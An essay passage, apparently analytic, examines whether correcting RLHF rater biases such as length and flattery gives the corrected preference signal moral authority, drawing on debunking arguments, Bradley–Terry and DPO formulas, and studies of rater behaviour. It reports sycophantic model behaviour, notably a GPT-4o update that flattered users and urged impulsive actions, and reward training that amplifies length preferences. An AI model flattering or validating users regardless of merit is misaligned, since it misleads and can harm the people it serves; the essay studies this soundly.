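# Does correcting known rater biases give the remaining human preference signal moral authority?

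## Human preference data and the argument that correction vindicates it

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them in part on human preferences. Raters (also called annotators or labellers) read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked. The pattern in the raters' choices is the preference signal. The dominant method of training on this signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

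Raters choose answers partly on merit, but they also tend to favour ones that are long, confident or flattering. A known bias is an influence of this kind that someone has identified and judged irrelevant to an answer's quality. Developers have several ways to remove known biases from the data, the trained system or public rankings of models. Any such step is a correction, and the preference signal that remains is the corrected signal.

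One could argue that correcting preference data for length and flattery leaves people's real view of which answer is better, and that an AI system's values ought to follow that view. One could also argue that finding a few bad reasons behind raters' choices is little evidence about the bad reasons nobody has found, and that even an unbiased rater could be wrong about morality or lack the authority to settle moral questions for everyone else.

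### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that her father, who has dementia and lives in a care home, asks her every afternoon when he is going home. He never will, but she has started to answer "soon", and she wants to know whether that is wrong. A language model produces two answers. The first, one paragraph long, is that "soon" is a lie, that his distress is a serious reason for telling it, and that talking with him about the house he misses might calm him without a lie. The second is six paragraphs long. It opens by praising her as a wonderful daughter, repeats the praise twice, and ends with the claim that nothing said out of love can be wrong. A rater picks the second answer.

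*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the simplest form of RLHF into four steps. Raters rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as which is more harmful. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority rule. They use the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

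The usual way to fit a reward model is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer A has a score r(A), and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. A comparison adds almost nothing to the sum when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and a lot when it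 scores below.

The formula determines only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the scores of both answers about the father would change nothing. A high score therefore means that raters would probably pick that answer over the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether any of the alternatives was good. The formula also has no term for a rater's reasons. If raters tend to pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers, the best-fitting scores rise with length, just as they rise with accuracy. Developers then apply the same scoring to answers that no rater has read.

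In an invented example, the long answer scores 2.0 and the short answer 1.0, so the formula predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers the long one. Suppose a developer then works out that 1.5 points of the long answer's score come purely from its length and flattery, and that the short answer gets nothing for either. Subtracting those 1.5 points reverses the verdict on a moral question, because the short answer now leads by half a point and has a 62% chance of being preferred.

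In the reinforcement learning step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the answers that score well. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. They maximise the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the drift. A larger β penalises drift more heavily.

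Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the last two of Coyne's steps and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. The trick is algebraic. If a model solves the penalised problem perfectly, then the score of any answer equals β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where π(A) is the probability that the trained model gives the answer and π₀(A) the probability that the starting model gave it. Since only the gap between two scores counts in the Bradley–Terry formula, the constant cancels:

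P(A beats B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

Developers can use direct preference optimization (DPO) to fit a language model's own probabilities to raters' choices without a separate reward model. They then have to make any correction for rater bias in the comparisons or the training formula. The question of whether the corrected signal has moral authority remains the same.

### Debunking and defeaters

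Distrust of the uncorrected signal resembles a familiar kind of philosophical argument, the debunking argument, which concludes that a judgement is unjustified because whatever caused it does not track the truth. In *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Sinclair quotes a well-known example from the philosopher Richard Joyce (2006). A person who has always believed that Napoleon lost at Waterloo discovers that somebody once slipped them a pill that causes this belief. Joyce grants that the discovery does not show the belief to be false, but he thinks it is enough "to place this belief on the dubious list".

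Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces arguments of this kind to two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off-track", meaning that it does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. One of his examples is a doting mother who thinks that whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so even if he had done the opposite. A rater who falls for flattery is in a similar position. She would still have picked the long answer if its six admiring paragraphs had concluded that "soon" is unforgivable.

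The causal premise requires that the off-track process leave no room for anything that does track the truth. An off-track influence somewhere in the history is not enough. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, and this does nothing to discredit relativity. Few raters' choices will fully meet the condition. The rater who picked the long answer may have enjoyed the praise on the user's behalf and also thought hard about lying to people with dementia. Her choice then keeps only some of its weight. McGrath allows for this in *Undercutting Defeat*, where discovering such an influence can cancel a justification or merely reduce the support it gives.

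Epistemologists call such a discovery an undercutting defeater, information that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. In Pollock's example from *Defeasible Reasoning*, an ornithologist named Herbert tells you that not all swans are white, and Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. You no longer have a reason to rely on Herbert, but he may still be right by accident. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief itself is false. For example, seeing a black swan rebuts the belief that all swans are white.

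The distinction matters for preference data. As with hearing from Simon, learning that raters like flattery weakens the case for the long answer without supporting the short one. If the short answer comes out ahead after a correction, it does so because of whatever else influenced the raters' choices, and the result is only as good as those other influences.

The mere possibility of a pill doesn't defeat a belief either. *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Cosker-Rowland, 2019) discusses jurors who have eyewitness, fingerprint and DNA evidence against a defendant. They would have believed him guilty even if a vast conspiracy had framed him, but their belief is justified because they have no good reason to suspect a conspiracy. On Cosker-Rowland's principle, a defeater requires good reason to think that the influence actually operated and that it would have produced the same impression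 even if the impression were false. Flattery easily meets both conditions.

### Local and global debunking

A local debunking argument casts doubt on some of our ethical beliefs, and a global one casts doubt on all of them. Joyce's argument about morality is global. He holds that we can explain our moral judgements by evolution without assuming that any of them is true, and that we therefore have no grounds for keeping them. Not every moral belief has its own evolutionary explanation, so Joyce, as Sinclair reports, changes the pill to one that makes you form beliefs about Napoleon in general, while random triggers in your surroundings determine what those beliefs are. The pill no longer explains any single belief by itself, but all of them are still suspect.

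A local argument needs two empirical claims. One is a debunking claim, that an irrelevant influence produced certain beliefs. The other, which Cosker-Rowland calls a vindicatory claim, is that the influence did not produce certain other beliefs. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, argues that evolution gave us our horror of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, but not the thought that one death is less of a tragedy than five. The case for correcting preference data likewise claims that length and flattery produced part of the raters' choices and that something better produced the rest.

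Critics of local arguments mostly object to the vindicatory half. Kahane thinks that anyone who debunks an opponent's belief should first rule out that the same or a similar influence shaped his own. He doubts that Singer can do this, because if concern for kin is an evolutionary distortion, then impartial concern for everybody, which extends it by reasoning, has the same problem. A developer who subtracts flattery from the scores faces a smaller version of this worry, because the judgement that flattery is irrelevant also came from people.

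Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, apply this discussion to the choice of values for AI. They write that correction may be an adequate reply to a debunking argument that leaves room for correcting our values. The most ambitious arguments leave no such room, because if all our values are irremediably mistaken, so are the ones we would use to correct them. The defender of corrected preference data therefore has to argue that the debunking applies to only some of our values.

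### What vindication would add

If the debunking stays local and the correction works, the doubt about flattery is gone. In Pollock's scheme, defeating a defeater reinstates the original argument, but only with the support it had before. A case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates this. You see a man who looks like Tom Grabit hide a library book under his coat and leave. Tom's mother says that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library. You then learn that she is a compulsive liar and that there is no twin. You may go back to believing that Tom took the book, but you have not had a better look at the man. If the light was bad, that is still a reason for doubt.

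To vindicate a judgement is to show that its origin gives positive reason to trust or follow it, which takes more than removing a doubt. Philosophers used to think that human nature could supply such a reason. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, had more confidence in the beliefs we form naturally, and Kahane observes that this would be rational if an all-knowing and benevolent God had implanted our dispositions. Perception offers a secular example. We plausibly evolved the ability to make judgements about boulders partly because it let our ancestors keep track of where the boulders were, so the explanation of these judgements gives us reason to trust them. Vindicating the corrected signal would require a comparable explanation of the judgements raters make when they compare two answers about a stranger's father.

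### Three things a rater's judgement can be

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and "moral authority" means something different in each. An explanation of why corrected preference data has moral authority would therefore have to depend on which role the raters fill.

In the extension role, a rater stands in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. She should pick the answer they would pick, and if they think she got it wrong, they have no reason not to overrule her. Coyne finds this role in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF. The researchers stated that they were "aligning to our preferences" and screened candidate raters partly by whether the candidates agreed with them at least 75% of the time. The signal in this role has only as much moral authority as the designers' own view.

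In the evidence role, the rater's judgement is evidence of some fact, and designers who ignore it are irrational. The fact may be the matter at issue, such as whether a medication dose is correct or whether it is wrong for the daughter to say "soon". It may also be what a community believes or prefers, such as whether most people would find an answer offensive. These two kinds of fact call for different raters. The judgement of someone with years of experience in dementia care might be good evidence about the daughter's situation but poor evidence about public opinion. Moral authority in this role is a kind of reliability, since the signal deserves deference because it tends to be right.

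In the authority role, the rater's judgement is a decision that gives designers a reason to act without first giving them a reason to believe anything. It counts because of who the raters are. Somewhat like a legislature, they can settle a dispute over the two answers without claiming to have found the correct one, although Coyne doubts that their discretion should be unlimited. On his account, a lone rater has no such standing, and a group would need at least to be representative of the public and have the designers' consent.

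A developer cannot claim all three at once. Coyne calls the combination of authority and extension inconsistent, since choosing raters for their agreement with the designers destroys the independence that authority requires. Evidence and authority can go together, as they arguably do in a jury. He also warns against misattribution, in which a company presents its raters as independent judges or representatives of the public while keeping control of the results, and so appears to hand over responsibility that it still holds. Someone arguing from corrected data can easily make the same mistake, by cleaning a signal until it matches what the designers consider good judgement and then describing it as what humanity prefers.

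### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument for vindication runs:

1. The influences on raters that developers have identified, such as length and flattery, are irrelevant to what matters in an answer.
2. Correction removes these influences from the preference signal and leaves the rest of it intact.
3. No comparably serious distorting influence remains.
4. What remains is the kind of thing that can carry moral authority.

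Therefore the corrected signal has moral authority.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, the fact that raters like praise is no longer a reason to distrust the 62% preference for the short answer. Each premise can fail separately. Some of the long answer's six paragraphs might have held useful advice about dementia, in which case the penalty on length removed something that mattered. Or a bias that nobody has yet identified or measured might still affect the corrected preferences. For example, raters who feel guilty about their own parents might prefer whichever answer excuses the daughter.

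Premise 4 has to supply the positive reason, but the word "can" leaves a gap, because something that can carry authority may still lack it. The argument works only if known and unidentified biases were all that kept the signal from having authority, which is an assumption about how much was there to begin with. For the extension role, this assumption is easy to grant but establishes very little, since it was already clear that a company can train its model on the company's own opinions. For the evidence role, it requires that unbiased raters tend to get moral questions right. For the authority role, it requires that these particular raters have the standing to decide what a machine should tell a woman about lying to her father, regardless of how accurate their judgments are.

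## When an influence on a rater counts as a bias

Premise 1 is that the influences developers have identified, such as length and flattery, are irrelevant to what matters in an answer. Whether these influences ought to count is a question about values, separate from the empirical question of whether they exist. The evidence that they exist is good, although raters vary more than a list of their biases suggests.

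### What raters reward

Some of the early evidence comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) described each pair of answers by 23 features and used logistic regression to estimate how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Other things being equal, raters favoured truthful answers, but they also somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. This match was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices.

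*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) studied how length correlates with reward in RLHF. The preference for long answers is now so familiar that Movva, Milli and colleagues, in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), controlled for it before looking for anything else. They searched without a list of suspected biases. For each of seven datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two texts down into a few recognisable features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. The researchers filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

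Confident answers win more often in some of these datasets. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowers an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points, and on Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified answer raises it by 8. But in PRISM, whose designers encouraged raters to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, asserting definitive opinions lowers it by 8 points. Headings, lists and bold type raise the win rate by 19 points on LMArena, a public site where users vote on pairs of answers. Flippant jokes raise it on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues caution that these are correlations, so a feature may predict a choice without having caused it.

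Raters' preference for answers that agree with the user depends on whether the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined about 64,000 comparisons from three datasets. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user's claim and judged whether the claim was valid. On 299 items that three of the researchers also labeled, the model matched their majority label 92% of the time. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating answer minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

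| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. In HH-RLHF, for example, raters chose the more validating answer 35.5% of the time overall and the less validating one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, best fits the usual account of flattery, because its voters lean most towards validation when the user's moral claim is invalid. Raters for Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to study diverse values, lean slightly the other way.

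People seem to like approval more reliably when their own conduct is at issue. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being someone whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. The same replies made them more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

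The live experiment doesn't isolate a taste for flattery. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable, according to a preprint under the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Some participants had presumably behaved well in their conflicts, and they may have rated the disapproving chatbot lower because it accused them unfairly. The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The two experiments with imagined disputes mostly avoid this problem, since the forum had already reached a verdict. However, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's verdicts may reflect the norms of one population.

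### Irrelevance is a verdict

Sharma and colleagues found that truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs each made raters more likely to prefer an answer. Most people would, with good reason, call truthfulness a merit and agreement a bias. That distinction doesn't come from the regression, which treats both features the same way and can show only that they influence raters' choices. Whether a feature should influence those choices depends on what answers are for.

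A low win rate can reflect either bias or good judgment. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers an answer's win rate by 34 points. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. If Movva and colleagues are right, the raters judged relevance well, and a developer who "corrected" them for anti-environmental bias would make the data worse. A reward model trained on the uncorrected data could still learn to mark sustainability down even where it is relevant.

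In April 2025, OpenAI ran into the problem that what people like can differ from what is good for them when it updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

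Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout.

The user test may have accurately measured what those users liked. OpenAI objected to the answers themselves, which its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), called "overly supportive but disingenuous". It judged them against its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

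In Coyne's extension role, raters stand in for the designers, so a feature's influence counts as a bias if the designers think the feature is irrelevant. In the evidence role, a developer has to show that the feature has no bearing on the facts that the raters are supposed to provide evidence of. The bias label is hardest to defend in the authority role. If a representative public knew what it was choosing and still wanted more supportive answers, a developer who called this a bias would be overruling the public's decision.

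### Length, warmth, agreement and refusals

A preference for longer answers is a bias when the extra words add nothing, but a word count can't distinguish those words from useful ones. Suppose the six-paragraph answer to the daughter had explained how to calm her father when he asks to go home and what to raise with the care home staff, instead of praising her. Raters would again have preferred the long answer, and its word count would again have predicted their choice, but the length would have come from useful detail. Community Alignment's raters favour actionable steps over abstract advice about mindset by 17 points, even when length stays the same. Practical steps usually take more words than slogans, so some of the apparent preference for length in ordinary data is probably a preference for practical help.

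Warmth also differs from flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave some participants a warm, human-sounding reply and others a neutral, machine-like one, and varied the verdict separately. The verdict changed how right participants felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the tone had no significant effect on either. An answer can therefore treat the daughter's exhaustion with respect without telling her that she is right. A penalty on warm language would remove the respect and leave any bad endorsement in place.

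In training, the two are harder to separate. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be supportive, but warns in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that qualities like this can have unintended side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind. They trained a small language model on grading criteria that emphasised values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when they trained it on criteria that suppressed the same values.

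Agreeing with the user is correct when the user is right. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters lean towards validation by about 14 points when the user makes a valid factual claim, and a blanket penalty on agreement would penalize those correct judgments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model trained on many such comparisons may still learn to associate agreement in general with reward. In that case, the raters had good reasons, but the model didn't learn them. To separate good agreement from bad, someone has to decide whether the user is right. This is easy if she has named the wrong capital of France, but if she thinks that lying to her father is fine, it requires answering the moral question that the raters were meant to help with.

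The dislike of refusals raises a different problem. An answer loses 31 points on LMArena for refusing a request, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found there. In the strongest examples, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied with unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly voted for the less safe one. The researchers reversed the labels of up to 1,000 such comparisons and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores did not fall significantly.

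Other raters have better reasons to dislike refusals. In PRISM, an answer loses 14 points if it declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic and gains 11 if it answers a question about abortion with substantive information. A person who asks for facts about abortion and gets a refusal has a fair complaint. But the raters of HH-RLHF prefer a refusal when the request is violent or illegal.

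The LMArena voters also don't fit the debunking argument very well. Someone swayed by flattery may not notice it, but a user who asks for toxic content and votes for the answer that supplies it probably knows why. The objection to his vote is that he wants something bad, which is a moral criticism and has little to do with a hidden cause. If developers call such votes biased, they present a moral disagreement with their users as a measurement error.

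### Why choices alone can't separate preference from bias

A developer might hope that enough data would settle which influences are biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot do this. They divide a person into a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is a policy π. A planner and a reward function are compatible with what she does if

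p(R) = π

The observer in their model already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, they choose the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is.

Suppose that a rater sees two kinds of comparison. When neither answer praises the user, she picks an honest answer over a dishonest one. When the dishonest answer also praises the user, she picks the dishonest one. All of these accounts fit her choices perfectly:

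- She values honesty, and praise distorts her judgement.
- She values honesty, values praise even more, and makes no mistakes.
- She dislikes honesty, dislikes praise even more, and always picks the answer she values least.
- She values nothing and chooses by a fixed habit.

Preferring the simplest account does not favour a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. By this measure, absurd accounts such as the fixed habit are very simple, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account has to describe human values and biases as well. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function, as in the third account, also gives the opposite values while making the program only slightly longer. The argument assumes a "reasonable"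 programming language, and the researchers concede that nobody has settled what counts as one, so this part of their result is only semi-formal.

The problem carries over to the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose that the score of an answer is the sum of its quality q and a bias b. Then

P(A beats B) = σ([q(A) + b(A)] − [q(B) + b(B)])

and the raters' choices can tell us only about the sums. In the earlier invented example, the short answer is better if 1.5 points of the long answer's score are bias, and the long answer is better if none of them are. Both versions predict that 73% of raters will choose the long answer. With more comparisons, a developer could estimate precisely how much length adds to the score, but would still have to decide whether to count that amount as quality or as bias.

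Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires normative assumptions, which no observation can supply. They compare this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. The conclusion also applies to uncorrected preference data, because a developer who trains on raw choices in effect sets b to zero for every answer. That is a normative assumption too, and usually a worse one.

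Their result doesn't make all normative assumptions equally good. They point out that people often agree about when others are being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. Hardly anyone would believe, for example, that a rater always picks what she values least. A developer could also assume that an influence is a bias if the raters would disown it. Cheng and colleagues report that participants frequently described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests they didn't think they were rewarding flattery. This test is sensible, but under it the influences on many LMArena voters wouldn't count as biases, because those voters might happily stand by their votes.

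### Rini's regress

If calling an influence a bias takes a value judgement, one can ask where that judgement came from. The philosopher Regina Rini (2016) made this into a general objection to arguments that debunk some moral judgements and keep others. Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, sets the objection out step by step, and it applies to flattery as follows:

1. To debunk a judgement, a person must claim that its cause does not track moral truth. A developer claims that praise for the daughter is no guide to whether she may lie to her father.
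2. This claim rests on other moral judgements, which Rini calls the basis set. The developer might think of particular people who received praise for things that were plainly wrong.
3. If the basis set is similar enough to the debunked judgements, the debunking gives some reason to doubt the basis set too. The developer is also a human being who likes approval.
4. A responsible debunker must therefore confirm that the basis set is reliable, by showing that its causes do track moral truth.
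5. This takes further moral judgements, which need confirmation in the same way, and so on without end.

Rini's conclusion is that the debunker never reaches the debunking conclusion unless the series stops somewhere.

Yeo thinks the regress of justification can stop early. His main example is a study by Liao and colleagues, in which people's verdicts on a runaway trolley case depended on which other case, if any, they had read first. Anyone who dismisses these verdicts has to claim that moral truth does not vary with reading order. Rini holds that we reach this claim by generalising from judgements about particular acts. Yeo replies that it can rest on our concept of morality. When someone's verdicts change with reading order, we reject them, and it doesn't occur to us to count them as evidence that the truth changed.

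He illustrates the point with a cat that always pounces when it sees a spider. Someone puts a spider in one box and a ball of dust in another, and the cat pounces on each box about half the time. An observer who doesn't know which box holds the spider can still conclude that the cat is bad at recognising spiders. Developers could similarly test whether raters favour answers that agree with the user, by showing them the same two answers to a moral dispute and changing only which side the user says she is on. If raters prefer whichever answer takes her side, they are not tracking who is right, and the developers can know this without settling the dispute.

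Length and flattery differ from reading order more than they first appear to. Reading order is external to the case that people judge, whereas length and praise are properties of the answers that raters compare. It is close to a conceptual truth that praising the daughter cannot make her lie permissible. But praise could make an answer to her better, since a good answer to an exhausted carer may include a kind word. Yeo's reply therefore works well when raters judge a moral claim, but less well when they judge a whole answer, as they do in most preference data.

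Some debunking arguments need no moral basis set. Yeo cites O'Neill, who argues that sympathy is an unreliable guide to which creatures are in pain, and so to moral questions that depend on pain. We can often make the same kind of argument about the confidence bias. If raters prefer a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug to a hesitant one that gives the right dose, a pharmacist can show that they are mistaken without using any moral theory.

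Yeo argues that a debunker who needs a basis set only has to check it for the flaw in question. Other researchers found that reading order does not change verdicts about pushing a person off a bridge to stop a trolley, so those verdicts can help support the case against order effects. A developer could similarly rely on people whose moral verdicts stay the same with or without praise. This would rule out only one flaw in those people, but Yeo considers it unreasonable to demand proof that they have no others, and he seems right for the narrow purpose of labelling flattery a bias.

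He also argues that a regress would usually weaken a debunking argument without cancelling it. Suppose that the claim about reading order gains 0.1 units of justification. A fraction D of this becomes doubt about the debunked judgements, a fraction S of that doubt spreads to the basis set because of their similarity, and a fraction B of the result comes back as lost support for the original claim. The net gain is

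0.1 − (0.1 × D × S × B)

If D is 0.5, S is 0.7 and B is 1, the claim keeps 0.065 of the 0.1. It loses all of it only if all three fractions equal 1. Nobody can measure justification in such units, but the formula shows why a developer's fondness for praise is a weak reason to give up the view that flattery misleads.

Yeo finally replies that debunking reveals a conflict among judgements we already hold. We have to resolve that conflict, and we can do so without first proving that our moral judgement is reliable in general, just as an optometrist can test a patient's eyes without refuting scepticism about the senses. He tentatively proposes that a debunking argument works if we are more justified in trusting the basis set than the judgements under attack, and if our trust in the basis set passes some threshold. The case against empty flattery easily meets both conditions. A developer who dismisses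 all expressions of sympathy as irrelevant would find them much harder to meet.

### Königs on morally irrelevant factors

The philosopher Königs (2020), quoted in the lecture notes *Debunking Arguments*, describes a more modest kind of argument. When people have different intuitions about two similar cases, they take this as evidence that the cases differ morally. If the intuitions respond to a factor without moral significance, they don't provide that evidence. The notes give the example of a person who can save a drowning child for 500 dollars. Many people think letting the child die is worse if the child is nearby than if the child is far away. If distance alone explains this, and distance doesn't matter morally, at least one of the two judgements is wrong.

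Like any undercutting defeater, the argument doesn't show which judgment is wrong. It also works only if it identifies the cause of the difference correctly. The lecturer uses the distance example only as an illustration, because he thinks later research showed that distance did not cause the difference.

With preference data, this kind of argument works best when raters compare an answer with a padded copy of it. If they prefer the copy, only the padding can explain their choice, and nobody thinks that padding makes advice better. Two ordinary answers differ in many ways, so a developer would first have to isolate the effect of length. Königs's argument doesn't answer Rini either, because it starts from the premise that a factor is irrelevant, and she asks what justifies that premise. The lecture notes then assume that her objection succeeds, but invite students to show that it fails.

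Premise 1 needs little defence when it refers to influences as specific as padding, praise that the user would have received whatever she had done, and agreement with plainly false claims. It is false of length, warmth, agreement and the dislike of refusals as general categories. However, developers can count an answer's words much more easily than they can tell which of them are padding.

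## How length penalties, separate reward heads and style controls work

Most corrections for length start from a count of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Developers can use the count to adjust the reward during training, to build a different reward model, or to rank finished models more fairly. According to Premise 2, a correction removes the raters' preference for padding and leaves the rest of their judgement intact. That depends on how length and merit are related, which developers can't learn from a token count.

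### Length penalties

The simplest correction charges a fixed price for every token:

r′(A) = r(A) − α|A|

Here |A| is the number of tokens in answer A, and α is the penalty per token. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues set α according to how much the rewards varied. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made α a constant for developers to tune, because the relation between reward and length keeps changing as the model's answers change during reinforcement learning.

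Suppose the short answer about the father has 120 tokens and a score of 1.0, and the six-paragraph answer has 600 tokens and a score of 2.0. With α at 0.001, the long answer still leads, 1.40 to 0.88, but with α at 0.003, the short answer leads, 0.64 to 0.20. The raters' choices don't determine which value of α is right, so a developer who sets α also chooses the verdict on lying to the father, probably without having considered his case.

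Developers try several penalty weights and compare the results. Chen and colleagues found that, among models whose answers had the same average length, those trained with the penalty got better marks from GPT-4 as judge. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results with a weight of 0.001. One model averaged 61.4% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.8% for its baseline, and scored 76.0% on school maths problems, against 83.9%. A second model did slightly better than its baseline. Both teams were comparing the penalty with their own methods, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its advocates would.

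Developers can also raise β, the weight that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Chen and colleagues found that this stops answers from getting longer, but the model also learns less of what raters want, and its scores from GPT-4 fall.

DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty into the goal of training and worked out what this implies for the raters' choices. If a model perfectly maximises r(A) − α|A| minus the usual penalty for drift, then

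r(A) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) + α|A| + a constant

As in ordinary DPO, the constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt compete:

P(A beats B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) + α(|A| − |B|))

The new term at the end attributes part of the raters' choices to length, so the model's own probabilities don't have to account for that part. As a result, training adjusts the model less when raters chose the longer answer and more when they chose the shorter one.

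Park and colleagues tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, small even for 2024. The answers that raters chose in HH-RLHF averaged 79.6 tokens, only about 5% longer than the 75.7-token average for the ones they rejected. Yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Training had greatly amplified a slight preference among raters, so the size of a bias in the data is a poor predictor of the size of its effect after training.

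With the length term, answers stayed close in length to the starting model's. The researchers then compared these models with ordinary DPO models whose answers a high β had kept just as short. With GPT-4 as the judge, the length-corrected models' win rates were close to 20% higher on HH-RLHF and close to 15% higher on summaries of Reddit posts. When β was the same, the length term made no statistically significant difference to the win rate. That is still a good result for the correction, since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and the corrected ones were much shorter. It suggests that most of the raters' other preferences survived, or at least those also reflected in GPT-4's judgments.

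### Separate reward heads

A length penalty adjusts the reward after the reward model has learned to score longer responses higher. Developers can instead confine that tendency to one part of the reward model and then remove that part.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, separated length from quality using two reward models trained together to predict the raters' choices. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million, learned at a faster rate, and received text with random noise added, which garbled the meaning but left the length unchanged. The researchers expected the small model to learn the preference for length and the main model to learn the rest, and they discarded the small model before reinforcement learning. This method doesn't need a token count. But it assumes that whatever a small model can learn from garbled text is a bias, and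 some simple merits might survive the noise too.

Chen and colleagues used a single reward model with two outputs. A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. ODIN computes two weighted sums, or heads, from the same features: r_Q, meant for quality, and r_L, meant for length. Training minimises the total of three terms. One is the usual loss for predicting the raters' choices, with the two heads added together:

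−log σ([r_Q(chosen) + r_L(chosen)] − [r_Q(rejected) + r_L(rejected)])
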